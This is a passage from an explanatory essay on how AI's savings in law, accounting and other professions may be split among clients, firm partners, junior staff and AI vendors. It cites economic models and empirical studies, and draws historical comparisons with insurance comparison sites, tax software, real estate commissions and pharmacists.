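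When the rival starts using AI, it becomes more attractive for matters where clients allow AI, and the premium firm loses some of that work. Zhang and colleagues assume that this work is also more price-sensitive. The premium firm is left with clients who are less likely to leave over price, so it can charge them more. This is the client-mix effect, a rise in a provider's price caused by the loss of its most price-sensitive clients or work.

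The price sensitivity of a piece of work can be measured as the share of it the firm loses by raising its price by one dollar. If the sensitivity is 0.002, the firm loses 0.2% of that work. If it is 0.01, the firm loses 1%. A firm that charges everyone the same price gains a dollar on every unit of work it keeps and loses its markup, the price minus the cost of doing the work, on every unit that leaves. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal, so

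markup = 1 ÷ (average price sensitivity of the remaining work, weighted by demand)

Suppose the firm has 50 units of work with a sensitivity of 0.002 and 50 units with a sensitivity of 0.01. Raising the price by a dollar brings in $100 and drives away 0.1 units of the first kind and 0.5 of the second. The firm loses its markup on each unit driven away, so the gain and the loss balance at a markup of $167. If the firm has only 20 units of the price-sensitive work, an extra dollar brings in $70 and drives away 0.3 units, and the markup is $233. With none of the price-sensitive work left, the markup would be $500.

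The amounts of work in this formula are what the firm sells at its best price, after clients have reacted to that price, not what it has left just after the rival improves. Suppose the firm starts with 50 units of each kind, and the rival's new tool would take half of the price-sensitive work if the firm kept its price. Putting 50 and 25 into the formula gives a markup of $214. But that higher price drives away more of the price-sensitive work, which makes a still higher price worthwhile. In this example, the markup settles at about $364, with the firm selling 34 units of the less sensitive work and only 3 or 4 of the price-sensitive work.

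The firm's markup has more than doubled, but its total margin has fallen from about $16,700 to about $13,500. It raises its price to limit that fall. Rising fees at leading firms as AI spreads therefore do not show that those firms are gaining. Some of their clients are gaining, because they now have a better option elsewhere. The clients who stay pay more than before, although their own matters have not changed.

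A better alternative can also lower a single posted price, as in the earlier example, if many clients have it and a modest cut will keep them.

A firm's average rate can also rise without any client paying more. Suppose a firm charges $1,000 an hour for high-stakes work and $500 for routine work, and sells 50 hours of each. If it loses 30 hours of routine work, its average rate rises from $750 to $857. Zhang and colleagues point out that we cannot distinguish this effect from a real price increase using total figures on realized rates. This limits what we can learn from their observation that the largest US firms' revenue grew 13% in 2025 on nearly flat hours.

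The pricing result depends on restrictive assumptions. Zhang and colleagues hold the rival's fee fixed, so the rival cannot cut it to compete for the premium firm's remaining clients. They also take the total amount of outside legal work as given and assume that work on which clients forbid AI is less price-sensitive. They say it is still untested whether the clients who will pay most are also the most likely to forbid AI.

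The premium firm's own use of AI pushes its price down. If the firm saves $50 on each unit of the price-sensitive work, it has more reason to keep that work. With 50 units of each kind at the best price, its markup over the old cost would be $125 rather than $167. Zhang and colleagues say their result does not mean AI always raises premium prices. All three work for micro1, a company that produces legal-AI benchmarks, though their pricing model uses no benchmark results.

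### What happened when generic drugs arrived

The idea that sellers can keep their pricing power when cheaper substitutes arrive is older than AI. During the 1980s, the share of prescriptions at US retail pharmacies that went to generic drugs roughly doubled. Generics are cheaper copies that other companies can sell once a patent expires. In *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals*, Frank and Salkever (1997) studied 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the early to mid-1980s and found that brand-name prices rose after generics arrived, while generic prices fell a lot.

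Economists call this the generic competition paradox. Saha and Xu (2021), in *Generic Competition Paradox Revisited*, list several studies that explain it by dividing buyers into brand-loyal and price-sensitive groups. Once the price-sensitive buyers have left, the brand's owner has little reason to keep the price down for the rest.

The parallel between branded drugs and professional advice is useful but imperfect. A generic has the same active ingredient as the original, so a buyer who switches takes little risk. Legal advice is a credence good, so a client who leaves a well-known law firm for a cheaper one that uses AI cannot easily tell whether the work is as good. Loyalty should therefore be stronger in law than it was for drugs, especially when a lot of money is at stake. But a law firm competes with other premium firms that can offer the same reassurance, while the owner of a drug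 brand has no rival selling the same brand.

### Cheaper advice and more clients

Cheaper advice might also bring in so many new clients that professionals end up with more work. Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

For example, suppose AI halves the hours a case takes and professionals halve their fee per case. If the elasticity is the same at every price, their total work changes as follows:

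| Elasticity of demand | Number of cases | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |

If professionals pass the whole saving on to clients, total hours rise only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. The threshold is higher if they keep some of the saving. If the hours per case halve but the fee falls by only a quarter, the elasticity has to be about 2.4 to keep total hours unchanged. A profession that holds its fees up will therefore earn a better margin on each case but attract far fewer new clients, and it may need fewer people.

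In the journal version of *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson formally assume that demand for every occupation's output is elastic, which rules out cases where an occupation becomes so productive that it saturates its market. They did not test this assumption, and they acknowledge that it may be wrong for accounting clerks, whose number might have fallen because businesses need only so much bookkeeping, rather than because fewer people were qualified to do it.

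Demand is probably elastic for the legal help that most people now go without. Someone who would pay at most $1,500 for a will becomes a client if AI cuts the lawyer's cost from $2,000 to $1,000. But a company that must have its accounts audited once a year won't buy a second audit just because the first got cheaper, although it may get a more thorough one.

In medicine, insured patients hardly notice the price of a visit, so whether doctors can fill the time AI saves them depends mostly on how many people are waiting for an appointment. The argument about extra demand is therefore more convincing for a busy family doctor than for an auditor.

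### When AI does the expert work too

The most serious objection to this argument is that AI no longer automates only the easy tasks. Autor and Thompson's data end in 2018, and they say in their lecture slides that the paper "predicts the past". In most of that period, programmers could automate a task only if someone could write down the rules for doing it. Experts can't do that for much of their work because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we know more than we can tell". Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that modern AI learns from examples and can pick up rules that nobody has stated, so there is no reason to expect it to automate only paperwork.

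AI's progress in law is hard to summarize in one number. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test by Vals AI, an evaluation company, on a set of legal tasks designed by Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. The best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. But in a separate run on 1,251 legal matters from the same benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 met on average about 83% of the individual grading criteria in each practice area. Legal work can be mostly right and still unusable, and it takes an expert to find the error. For now that helps the lawyers who can do the checking, but it will help them less as models make fewer errors.

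In Autor and Thompson's model, pay rises as machines take over more of a job and peaks just before they can do the last expert task. Rising fees in 2026 therefore don't show how close a profession is to that peak. In chess and Go, teams of a human and a machine briefly beat both humans and machines playing alone, until the machines became good enough that the human added nothing.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe a race between productivity and scarcity. AI raises wages by making workers more productive, but lowers them by letting more people do the job. Lichtinger reports suggestive evidence that the predicted productivity gains are larger in occupations that need a lot of expertise. If that holds, those gains could outweigh the loss of scarcity for highly trained professionals for a while.

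New kinds of expertise may also replace the old ones. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new types of work have created new fields of expertise that command higher pay. This is better news for workers in general than for today's professionals. Autor and Thompson note that the people who gain from new expertise are usually not those whose expertise has become obsolete, and that radiologists who lose out to AI probably won't become AI researchers.

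This objection is weaker against the client-mix effect, which depends on what clients will accept as well as on what AI can do. A company with a billion-dollar lawsuit may insist on a famous firm even if a cheaper one with AI would do just as well. But clients restrict AI partly because it is unreliable. If it becomes reliable enough that their own lawyers advise them to allow it, cheaper rivals will be able to compete for more of the premium firm's work, including the high-stakes work that supports its fees.

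## The case that the gains go to AI companies, firm owners and senior professionals

Most large legal, audit and banking jobs go to firms, where a few owners employ many juniors and rent software from an AI vendor. The client's bill can stay the same while money moves from the juniors to the partners, or from the partners to the vendor. The first two views leave out these shifts because they treat the professional as one person selling advice to a client. Under the third view, it is therefore a mistake to treat experts as one group.

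### What a dominant AI vendor could charge

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an industry whose firms all rent AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier can charge a usage fee on each unit of work, an access fee for using the AI at all, or both. A firm adopts the AI only if doing so leaves it at least as well off as working without AI while its rivals use it. This limits what the supplier can charge, and Athey and Scott Morton find that it usually charges the maximum.

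In a simplified example with invented numbers, a job takes $400 of senior time and $600 of junior time, and firms charge 50% above that cost to cover overheads of $100,000 a year. AI can do all the junior work and costs the vendor almost nothing to run.

Once every firm has adopted AI, the displaced juniors compete for other work and their pay falls, say by a third. A firm that went back to using juniors would then spend only $800 per job, so the vendor can charge at most $400, rather than the $600 the juniors used to cost.

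| | Cost per job | Client pays | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 | $1,500 | 100 |
| AI at almost no charge | $400 | $600 | 100 |
| Usage fee of $400 | $800 | $1,200 | 100 |
| Usage fee of $320 and access fee of $23,500 | $720 | $1,080 | 81 |

With the $400 fee, the client saves $300 instead of the $900 that nearly free AI would save. All $300 comes from the fall in junior pay, because the vendor takes everything else.

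The last row shows what happens if a regulator caps the usage fee at $320. A firm using AI then has costs 10% lower than one that doesn't. If clients are as willing to switch firms as the 50% markup implies, that advantage raises the firm's yearly margin on jobs from $100,000 to about $123,500, and the vendor can collect the extra $23,500 as an access fee. This fee adds to each firm's overheads, so if clients' total spending is unchanged, the market can support only 81 firms. Clients in the model value having more firms to choose from, and on these numbers the loss of choice exactly cancels the benefit of the lower price. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators would have to limit both fees.

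Raising the usage fee doesn't bring the juniors' jobs back, because a firm that has adopted AI no longer needs juniors. Workers can therefore lose their jobs to AI and then face higher prices for the industry's services when a vendor with market power raises its fee.

This depends on the vendor having no close competitor. Suppose a tool saves a law firm $6,000 of staff time on a matter, as in the earlier example, and a rival's tool saves $5,500 and costs $55. The vendor of the better tool can then charge at most $555, which is the rival's price plus the extra $500 saved, however much AI saves in total.

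### What legal tools cost in 2026

Legal AI vendors already charge both per user and by usage, though few publish their prices. Vaquill, a competing vendor, estimates that Harvey charges $1,200 to $2,000 or more per user per month, and that its smaller rival Legora charges $300 to $800. Both also sell metered plans. A lawyer who bills 1,800 hours a year at $500 an hour brings in $900,000, so Harvey would cost 1.6% to 2.7% of that at those prices. Vaquill says setup, training and support add 30% to 50% to the first-year cost.

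A minimum order charges small firms the same fixed amount for access as larger ones. According to Vaquill, analysts put Harvey's minimum at about 25 seats for 12 months, or $360,000. If the estimate is right, a five-lawyer firm would have to pay $72,000 per lawyer, so only larger firms can afford the tool.

However, customers seem to pay much less. Sacra's *Filevine versus Harvey and Legora pricing* puts Harvey's annual recurring revenue at $300 million in May 2026. Spellbook's *Harvey AI Pricing*, also from a competitor, says that Harvey serves more than 100,000 lawyers. That works out to at most $250 per lawyer per month, about a fifth of Vaquill's lowest estimate. Some of those lawyers may have only limited access, but large discounts more likely explain most of the gap.

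Sacra's *Price Concessions Preserve Incumbents* explains that vendors discount because law firms can get similar output from ChatGPT's business version or from CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant. For the same reason, Harvey and Legora have accepted orders of as few as five seats and terms of six months. A vendor whose tool a firm already uses can usually keep the account by cutting its price just enough that switching isn't worth the trouble.

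In 2026, competition seems to be keeping AI vendors' share of the gains small. Large law firms in the Citi survey were spending only a tiny fraction of their revenue on generative AI. But legal AI companies also have suppliers, and Athey and Scott Morton warn that a single bottleneck between the chips and the finished application can keep prices high. They see open models, which anyone can download and run, as one check on those prices.

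The cap on fees also assumes that firms can go back to the old way. A firm that hasn't trained juniors for ten years would find that very expensive, so the vendor could charge it more. Athey and Scott Morton raise the same worry about countries that let their own capabilities lapse.

### Charging for results

Some vendors want to charge for what their software achieves. Hoffman (2026), in *AI Is changing the price of work*, describes Rogo, a startup that sells software to investment banks. Rogo charges per user today but is exploring ways to take a share of the fees it helps banks earn on mergers and stock market listings. ProsperAI checks patients' insurance before medical procedures, work that most hospitals now pay people to do at a rate per phone minute. It is moving toward charging for each successful authorization.

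Under a per-user price, a bank pays the same whether its bankers close a small deal or a large one. A share of revenue lets the vendor charge more where the work is worth more, so the vendor could capture more of the gain than it would with a single usage fee. The vendor would also want the bank's fees to stay high. If it takes 1% of a $20 million fee, it earns $200,000, and it loses $50,000 of that if the bank's client bargains the fee down to $15 million.

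ProsperAI's plan doesn't have this problem, because a hospital pays nothing when the software fails and has no reason to care how long the call takes. Hoffman thinks paying for outcomes is the right move overall, although it may take money from powerful law firms and banks and will almost certainly eliminate jobs. Hoffman quotes a venture capitalist who predicts the change and has invested in ProsperAI. A vendor can demand a share of the outcome only if the customer can't get the same result from a flat-price tool.

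### Why partners can gain when staff do not

A hypothetical law firm with 10 partners and 40 associates collects $40 million a year. It pays each associate $250,000 and spends another $10 million on everything else, which leaves a profit of $2 million per partner. AI tools costing $800,000 a year then let 30 associates do the work of 40. If fees hold, profit rises to $2.17 million per partner. Each remaining associate produces a third more than before, but the firm doesn't need to pay them more, because their pay depends on what other firms would offer and those firms are cutting associates too.

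The partners lose this gain if clients win a fee cut of more than 4.25%. The firm can also raise profit per partner by promoting fewer people. If one partner retires and the firm does not replace them, the other nine earn $2.41 million each.

Makridis and Johnston estimated how the gains divide between workers and owners across the US economy. Using employer records from 2017 to 2024, they compared industries in different states whose mix of occupations made them more or less exposed to AI. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised output by about 10% and total wages by 4.8%. Since wages are roughly 60% of output, workers got about 29 cents of each extra dollar (0.6 × 4.8 / 10), and the rest went to profits.

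This comes closest to measuring the owners' share directly, but it fits professional firms poorly. The effects began in 2021, when few law or accounting firms were using generative AI. A partner's income also counts as profit, so in a partnership the 71 cents would include pay for the partners' own work. Makridis and Johnston leave open whether competition will eventually erode these profits.

At least in law, the most profitable firms have not been the quickest to adopt AI. Zhang and colleagues found that firms with lower revenue per lawyer report using it more extensively, which is consistent with their argument that AI helps challenger firms first.

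Private equity funds have been buying into accounting firms, medical practices and financial advisory firms, and the price they pay can determine who collects the gains from AI. Suppose a practice earns $2 million a year and sells for ten times that, $20 million. If competing buyers expect AI to add $500,000 to yearly profit, they bid the price up to $25 million. The partners who sell collect the expected gain at once. The fund profits only if AI does better than the bidders expected, and it loses if clients or insurers push fees down. Younger professionals who would once have bought a partnership share now work for a salary and receive neither the sale proceeds nor the fund's profits.

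Anyone can buy shares in a listed AI company, but stock ownership is very unequal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, cites Morgan Stanley figures showing that the top 20% of US earners hold 87% of directly owned stocks and mutual funds. Many senior professionals are in that group and could make up some of their lost fees through their investments, but a paralegal probably could not make up lost wages this way.

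### Which professionals AI favors

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) explain why the distribution of gains depends on whether AI can work alone. In their model, people face problems of varying difficulty and can solve only those within their knowledge. Less knowledgeable people handle the ordinary cases and pass the rest to more knowledgeable people, called solvers. A law firm with associates and partners works similarly. The solvers' time is the bottleneck, whereas firms can run as many copies of the AI as their computing power allows.

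If AI can only assist, the least knowledgeable people gain most. An associate can ask it the questions that used to go to a partner, and it can't take over the associate's own cases. The partner faces competition as an adviser and still needs people to do the routine work.

If the AI can also handle cases alone, the most knowledgeable people gain most, because they get cheap help with routine work and have more time for the hardest problems. The effect on everyone else depends on the AI's level of knowledge. If it is at an associate's level, it competes with associates for cases. The best partners also switch to supervising AI, so associates have to get help from weaker partners, and the least knowledgeable people end up worse off. If the AI is at a partner's level, even the least knowledgeable people gain, because they can get good advice cheaply. The weakest partners go back to routine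 cases.

Total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a rule allowing only AI that assists people would protect junior professionals but leave everyone else somewhat worse off.

This helps reconcile evidence that seems contradictory. In the early experiments where weaker workers gained most, such as the ChatGPT writing experiment that Autor described, people used AI as an assistant, whereas newer legal tools attempt whole assignments. As these tools improve, the gains should shift toward senior people. However, the model leaves out licensing rules, and the most senior people gain only as long as they know things the AI doesn't.

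### The lost apprenticeship

Juniors accept long hours partly because they learn from the people they work for. In Ide (2026), *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, every expert was once a novice who learned by working beside an older expert. This kind of knowledge is hard to write down, and a lender can't repossess it, so novices can't borrow to pay for good training. Instead, they accept low wages in exchange for it. But wages can't fall below zero, so more novices want to work for the best experts than those experts can hire. AI that does entry-level work makes novices' labor less valuable, so they have less to offer in return for training.

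In the model, each novice becomes as skilled as their mentor. In one of Ide's illustrations, each working expert has 1.7 novices. There are as many experts as novices, so the best 59% of experts (1 ÷ 1.7) can employ every novice, and the weakest 41% train nobody. Each generation is therefore better than the last. In the long run, output is multiplied each generation by the number of novices per working expert, raised to a power that depends on how much the best experts stand out. With a power of 0.5, output grows by about 30% per generation.

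Now suppose AI takes over some of the novices' tasks, so that each expert needs only 1.4 novices. Every novice still finds a job, but it now takes the best 71% of experts to employ them all, so some novices learn from weaker mentors. Output jumps at first because machines do the automated tasks better and more experts are working. Growth then falls to about 18% per generation. If a generation lasts ten years, that is 1.7% a year instead of 2.7%. These numbers are illustrative, but AI could damage training in this way without causing any junior unemployment.

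AI might also have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts enough supervision time to take on more projects and train more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on junior employment fits displacement better, but that evidence doesn't show who the remaining juniors work for. The model also assumes that learning depends on a human mentor, although Ide considers versions in which people also develop skills on their own. An AI tool that explained its reasoning well could teach juniors some of what they used to learn from partners.

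If Ide is right, today's senior professionals gain because they pay less for routine work now and will face fewer competitors with comparable skills later. Clients will be worse off in the long run as a result.

### Are juniors losing jobs?

The most widely discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.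 Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so programmers alone do not explain it. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

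In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job advertisements from about 280,000 US firms to compare firms that adopted generative AI with those that didn't. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Junior employment at the 10,433 adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters after the end of 2022, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. The drop came so soon after ChatGPT's release that Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

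The main evidence against an effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The study is the most relevant one for the professions because its 11 occupations included accountants, legal professionals and financial advisers. Using chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in any of the 11, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use.

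These results can all be correct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison includes everything that affected exposed occupations after 2022, including causes other than AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison measures only the difference between workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that don't. If both kinds of workplace cut junior hiring equally because they expect AI to do the work, the cuts won't appear in the Danish comparison. Advertising for an AI specialist is also a much bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. The Danish data end in December 2024, before AI tools could do many long assignments alone, and the US gap has kept widening since then.

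*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) shows that other causes could easily produce the same pattern. In US employer records, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% by the end of 2025, relative to other industries and to older workers. The same measure fell by about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008 one. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but not this time.

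Evidence from job advertisements also conflicts. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that junior and senior postings in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that US entry-level postings fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior postings rose 14.7%. The Indeed figures cover all occupations and a later period, so AI may explain only part of the difference.

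### Are juniors losing pay?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were adjusting through hiring, not base pay. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, reached a different conclusion by looking at pay for newly filled positions in US finance, professional services and other knowledge-intensive industries. By 2026, starting pay in occupations near the top of the exposure ranking had fallen by about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, relative to occupations near the bottom. Starting pay for senior positions had not changed measurably.

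Starting pay usually changes before the pay of existing staff, which may explain the disagreement. Azar and colleagues also use data from a company that estimates much of the starting pay from job advertisements, visa applications and salary websites. When they used official wage statistics for all workers, they found a smaller fall of 4.9%.

Azar and colleagues also found that people in exposed occupations had become less likely to move straight to another job, by 2.8 percentage points a year, or more than a quarter of the earlier rate. Pay had less influence on their decisions to leave, which suggests that employers have more power to set wages. AI has worsened the junior's best alternative in the earlier bargaining formula, while it could improve the client's.

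Makridis and Johnston, however, found that hourly wages rose slightly more in exposed jobs through 2024, and more for workers aged 22 to 30 than for older ones. Their figures include people who moved into better-paid occupations, while Azar and colleagues measured pay within an occupation. An Apollo Global Management study described by Lichtenberg agrees more closely with Azar and colleagues. It found that after 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, with no significant effect on the best-paid quarter of workers. Only 11 of the study's 321 occupations counted as highly exposed.

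The evidence that juniors are doing worse is fairly good, but the evidence that seniors are gaining is weak. Neither Azar and colleagues nor Hosseini and Lichtinger found a jump in senior pay or employment after ChatGPT's release. Payroll data would miss much of any such gain, because equity partners are paid from profits. But the savings on junior staff could just as well have gone to clients through lower fees.

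## What earlier automation did to professional fees and pay

Generative AI has been in professional use for only a few years, too short a time to see who will keep the savings in the long run. The effects of older technologies have had more time to appear. Customers used some of these technologies to compare insurance prices, file their own taxes or look for a house. Pharmacists, trial lawyers and taxi drivers used others, which changed the value of their knowledge.

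### Comparing life insurance online

Term life insurance pays out if the customer dies within a fixed period, such as one year or five. Until the mid-1990s, someone who wanted the cheapest policy had to call one insurer after another or trust a broker. Around 1996, websites appeared where customers could enter their age, medical history and desired coverage and see dozens of quotes within seconds. Most sites did not sell the policies, and buyers still had to go to the insurer and take a blood test.

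Brown and Goolsbee (2002), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, measured how the sites affected prices. They had data on almost 11,000 term life policies that Americans bought between 1992 and 1997, but didn't know which buyers had gone online. So they used a separate survey of nearly 100,000 people to estimate how many in each age group in each state used the Internet and had looked up insurance there. Then they checked whether prices fell faster for groups that went online faster, after allowing for smoking, sex, occupation and the size and length of the policy.

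Prices did fall faster for those groups. The price of an identical policy dropped by about a quarter over the period, and roughly three-quarters of that drop came after 1995. Brown and Goolsbee attribute a fall of 8% to 15% to the growth of Internet use between 1995 and 1997. Americans were paying $1.44 billion a year for new term policies, so this saved buyers $115 million to $215 million a year.

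Two further results make it unlikely that something else caused the drop. Going online had no effect on term prices before the comparison sites opened. It also had no effect on the price of whole life insurance, which covers the customer until death and builds up savings, and which the sites did not list. If healthier customers had caused the drop, whole life insurance would have become cheaper too.

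The benefit seems to have spread beyond the people who used the sites. When the share of a group researching insurance online rose by one percentage point, the group's average price fell by about 2.5%. If only the additional researchers had benefited, each would have had to save 250% of the price, which is impossible. Insurers probably charged everyone in the group less because more of them might compare prices, just as the expert with a single posted price lowers it once enough clients have an alternative. Brown and Goolsbee are cautious about this inference because people shopping for life insurance were probably more likely than the rest of their group to research it online.

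The study cannot show whether the lost income came from insurers' profits, brokers' commissions or both. It also does not identify the insurers, so it cannot rule out that some buyers saved money by choosing a worse company. The choice of company matters less for a short-term policy that only pays a fixed sum, especially because state guarantee funds cover part of the loss if an insurer fails.

### Tax software and the free version

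Tax software replaced more of the expert's work than a price comparison did. It collects the information a preparer would collect, does the arithmetic and files the return. But paid preparers still handle about half of US individual returns. The profession is unusually open because in most states anyone can prepare returns for money. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had no authority to license preparers.

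Filers who switched to software mostly paid less than a preparer would have charged, but the software makers kept a good part of the difference. If a preparer charges $250 and a filer would pay $100 to avoid the time and worry of doing the return with software, the filer will pay up to $150 for the software, although another copy costs its maker almost nothing. A higher preparer's fee raises that limit, which helps explain why Intuit, the maker of the market leader, TurboTax, charges more for returns with self-employment income, as preparers do. By the mid-2020s Intuit's consumer tax business was bringing in more than $4 billion a year.

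An equally good free program would lower that ceiling to zero, and the industry worked to prevent one. In 2002 a group of software companies agreed with the IRS to offer free software to low- and middle-income filers, under an arrangement called Free File. In return, the IRS promised not to build its own. About 70% of taxpayers eventually qualified, but fewer than 3% used it.

In 2019 reporters discovered that Intuit had hidden its Free File page from search engines while advertising a different "free" product that charged many users once they reached certain forms. At the end of that year, the IRS withdrew its promise not to offer its own filing software. Intuit left the program in 2021, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $141 million to settle claims by all 50 states that it had misled customers, without admitting wrongdoing. The IRS tested its own program, Direct File, in 2024. About 300,000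 people used it in 2025, and the Trump administration then canceled it.

These facts are weaker evidence than the life insurance study, because nobody can observe what preparers would have charged without the software. They show, though, that a tool that costs little to supply need not have a low price. Filers could use software instead of a preparer, but few had a good alternative to the leading software.

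### Online listings and the agent's commission

The commission on American home sales is the best-known example of a fee that technology barely changed. Sellers traditionally paid about 6% of the sale price, split between their own agent and the buyer's agent. Agents listed houses on a Multiple Listing Service (MLS), a local database that only they could use directly. Websites such as Zillow and Redfin later let buyers search for houses themselves.

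Percentage commissions give real estate agents a reason to sell too quickly. According to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a summary of research by Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, the buyer's and seller's agents each pass about half of their 3% commission to their firms, so the seller's agent keeps about 1.5%. If holding out for a better offer adds $10,000 to the price, the seller gets $9,400 after commission and the agent gets about $150, probably for several more weeks of work.

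Levitt and Syverson compared about 98,000 home sales in the Chicago suburbs, including roughly 3,300 of agents' own homes. Agents left their own homes on the market almost 10 days longer and sold them for 3.7% more than clients' similar homes. On a $300,000 house, that is about $11,000. Sellers who rely on an agent's advice about when to accept an offer may therefore lose nearly as much as they pay in commission to each side's agent, and perhaps more.

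The Internet also gave home sellers a way to do without an agent. A website started in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1998 let owners advertise their own homes for a flat fee, which was $150 for most of the following years. Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2007), in *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*, matched the site's records with the local multiple listing service and the city's property files, which gave them 15,606 listings up to 2004. By 2004, about a quarter of listings started on the site.

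Owners who used the site got at least as good a price as sellers with agents. At first their prices seemed about 3% higher, but patient sellers and good bargainers may be more likely to try selling on their own. When Hendel and colleagues looked at people who had sold one home through the site and another through an agent, the difference disappeared. The seller of a $200,000 house who paid $150 instead of a 6% commission was therefore $11,850 better off, or $5,850 if the seller still had to pay 3% to the buyer's agent.

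The advantage of using an agent was speed. Homes that started on the website took about 20 days longer to sell, mainly because more than a fifth of them failed to sell there and moved to an agent. Hendel and colleagues conclude that sellers were paying the whole commission for convenience. Madison is a college town and may be unusual, but the study shows that the website was a cheap, popular and good alternative to agents.

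Nevertheless, agents' rates fell only slightly. In *Commissions and Omissions*, a Federal Reserve note, Banerjee and Paciorek (2025) used more than 45 million listings to track the rate that sellers offered to buyers' agents. It fell from about 3% in the late 1990s to about 2.7% in the early 2020s. Rising house prices can explain more than half of that decline, since agents may accept a lower rate on a more expensive house. The fee in dollars rose, because the median house price almost doubled after adjusting for inflation. If a house once sold for $200,000 and the buyer's agent earned $6,000, it would now sell for nearly $400,000 and the agent would earn close to $10,800.

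Rates also cluster in ways that are hard to explain by costs. In 2022 the most common rate nationally was still 3%, while about half of the listings in the New York area offered exactly 2%. Banerjee and Paciorek think local custom matters because sellers and brokers who depart from it are at a disadvantage. They cite research showing that homes offering a low commission take longer to sell and are less likely to sell at all, and that agents at larger firms are less willing to work with discount brokers. A buyer's agent who expects $6,000 from one house and $10,000 from another has a reason to favor the second when showing homes, a practice economists call steering. Buyers had little reason to object because they did not pay the agent directly.

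High commissions have not made most agents rich, however, because becoming an agent is easy. Suppose 100 agents each sell six houses a year at $200,000 and take 3%, which brings them $36,000 each. If prices double and the rate stays the same, their income doubles at first. This attracts newcomers until 200 agents each sell three houses and earn $36,000 again, although home sellers now pay twice as much in total. Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020) point out that easy entry combined with fixed commission rates leaves much of the market to inexperienced agents, especially after a boom. Most of the economic rent is lost in the time that too many agents spend looking for clients.

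### After the Realtors' settlement

A jury awarded home sellers $1.8 billion in a suit against the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the main trade body, and several large brokerages. In a 2024 settlement, NAR agreed to pay $418 million and to stop agents from advertising the buyer's agent's commission in MLS listings. Buyers now have to sign an agreement that sets out what their own agent will be paid. An appeals court upheld the settlement in August 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*).

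Commissions dipped at first and then recovered. According to the brokerage Redfin, the average buyer's agent received 2.42% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 2.36% a year earlier. Redfin's data come from its own agents and the partners to whom it refers customers. Ostrowski, in *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money* (December 2026), wrote that the savings had still not arrived.

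Data from before the settlement may help explain why. Banerjee and Paciorek found that 15 states already required buyers and agents to sign such agreements, with no measurable effect on commission rates. In recent surveys, over a third of buyers and sellers did not know that they could negotiate, and almost half did not know how much their agent received. A form that states the price is not much help to a buyer who has already chosen an agent and assumes that 3% is the standard rate.

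If commissions did fall, it is not obvious who would gain. Banerjee and Paciorek describe one model in which sellers and buyers share the savings through lower house prices. In another, cheaper transactions make owning a home more attractive, which raises prices and makes homes harder for first-time buyers to afford. Much of the gain in the second model goes to existing homeowners.

### Why pharmacists kept their pay

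Pharmacists used to mix many medicines themselves. Over the twentieth century, drug companies took over that work and sold finished pills in standard doses. Computers later showed patients' records and drug interaction warnings to whichever pharmacist was on duty. These changes seem to have taken away much of what made pharmacists experts.

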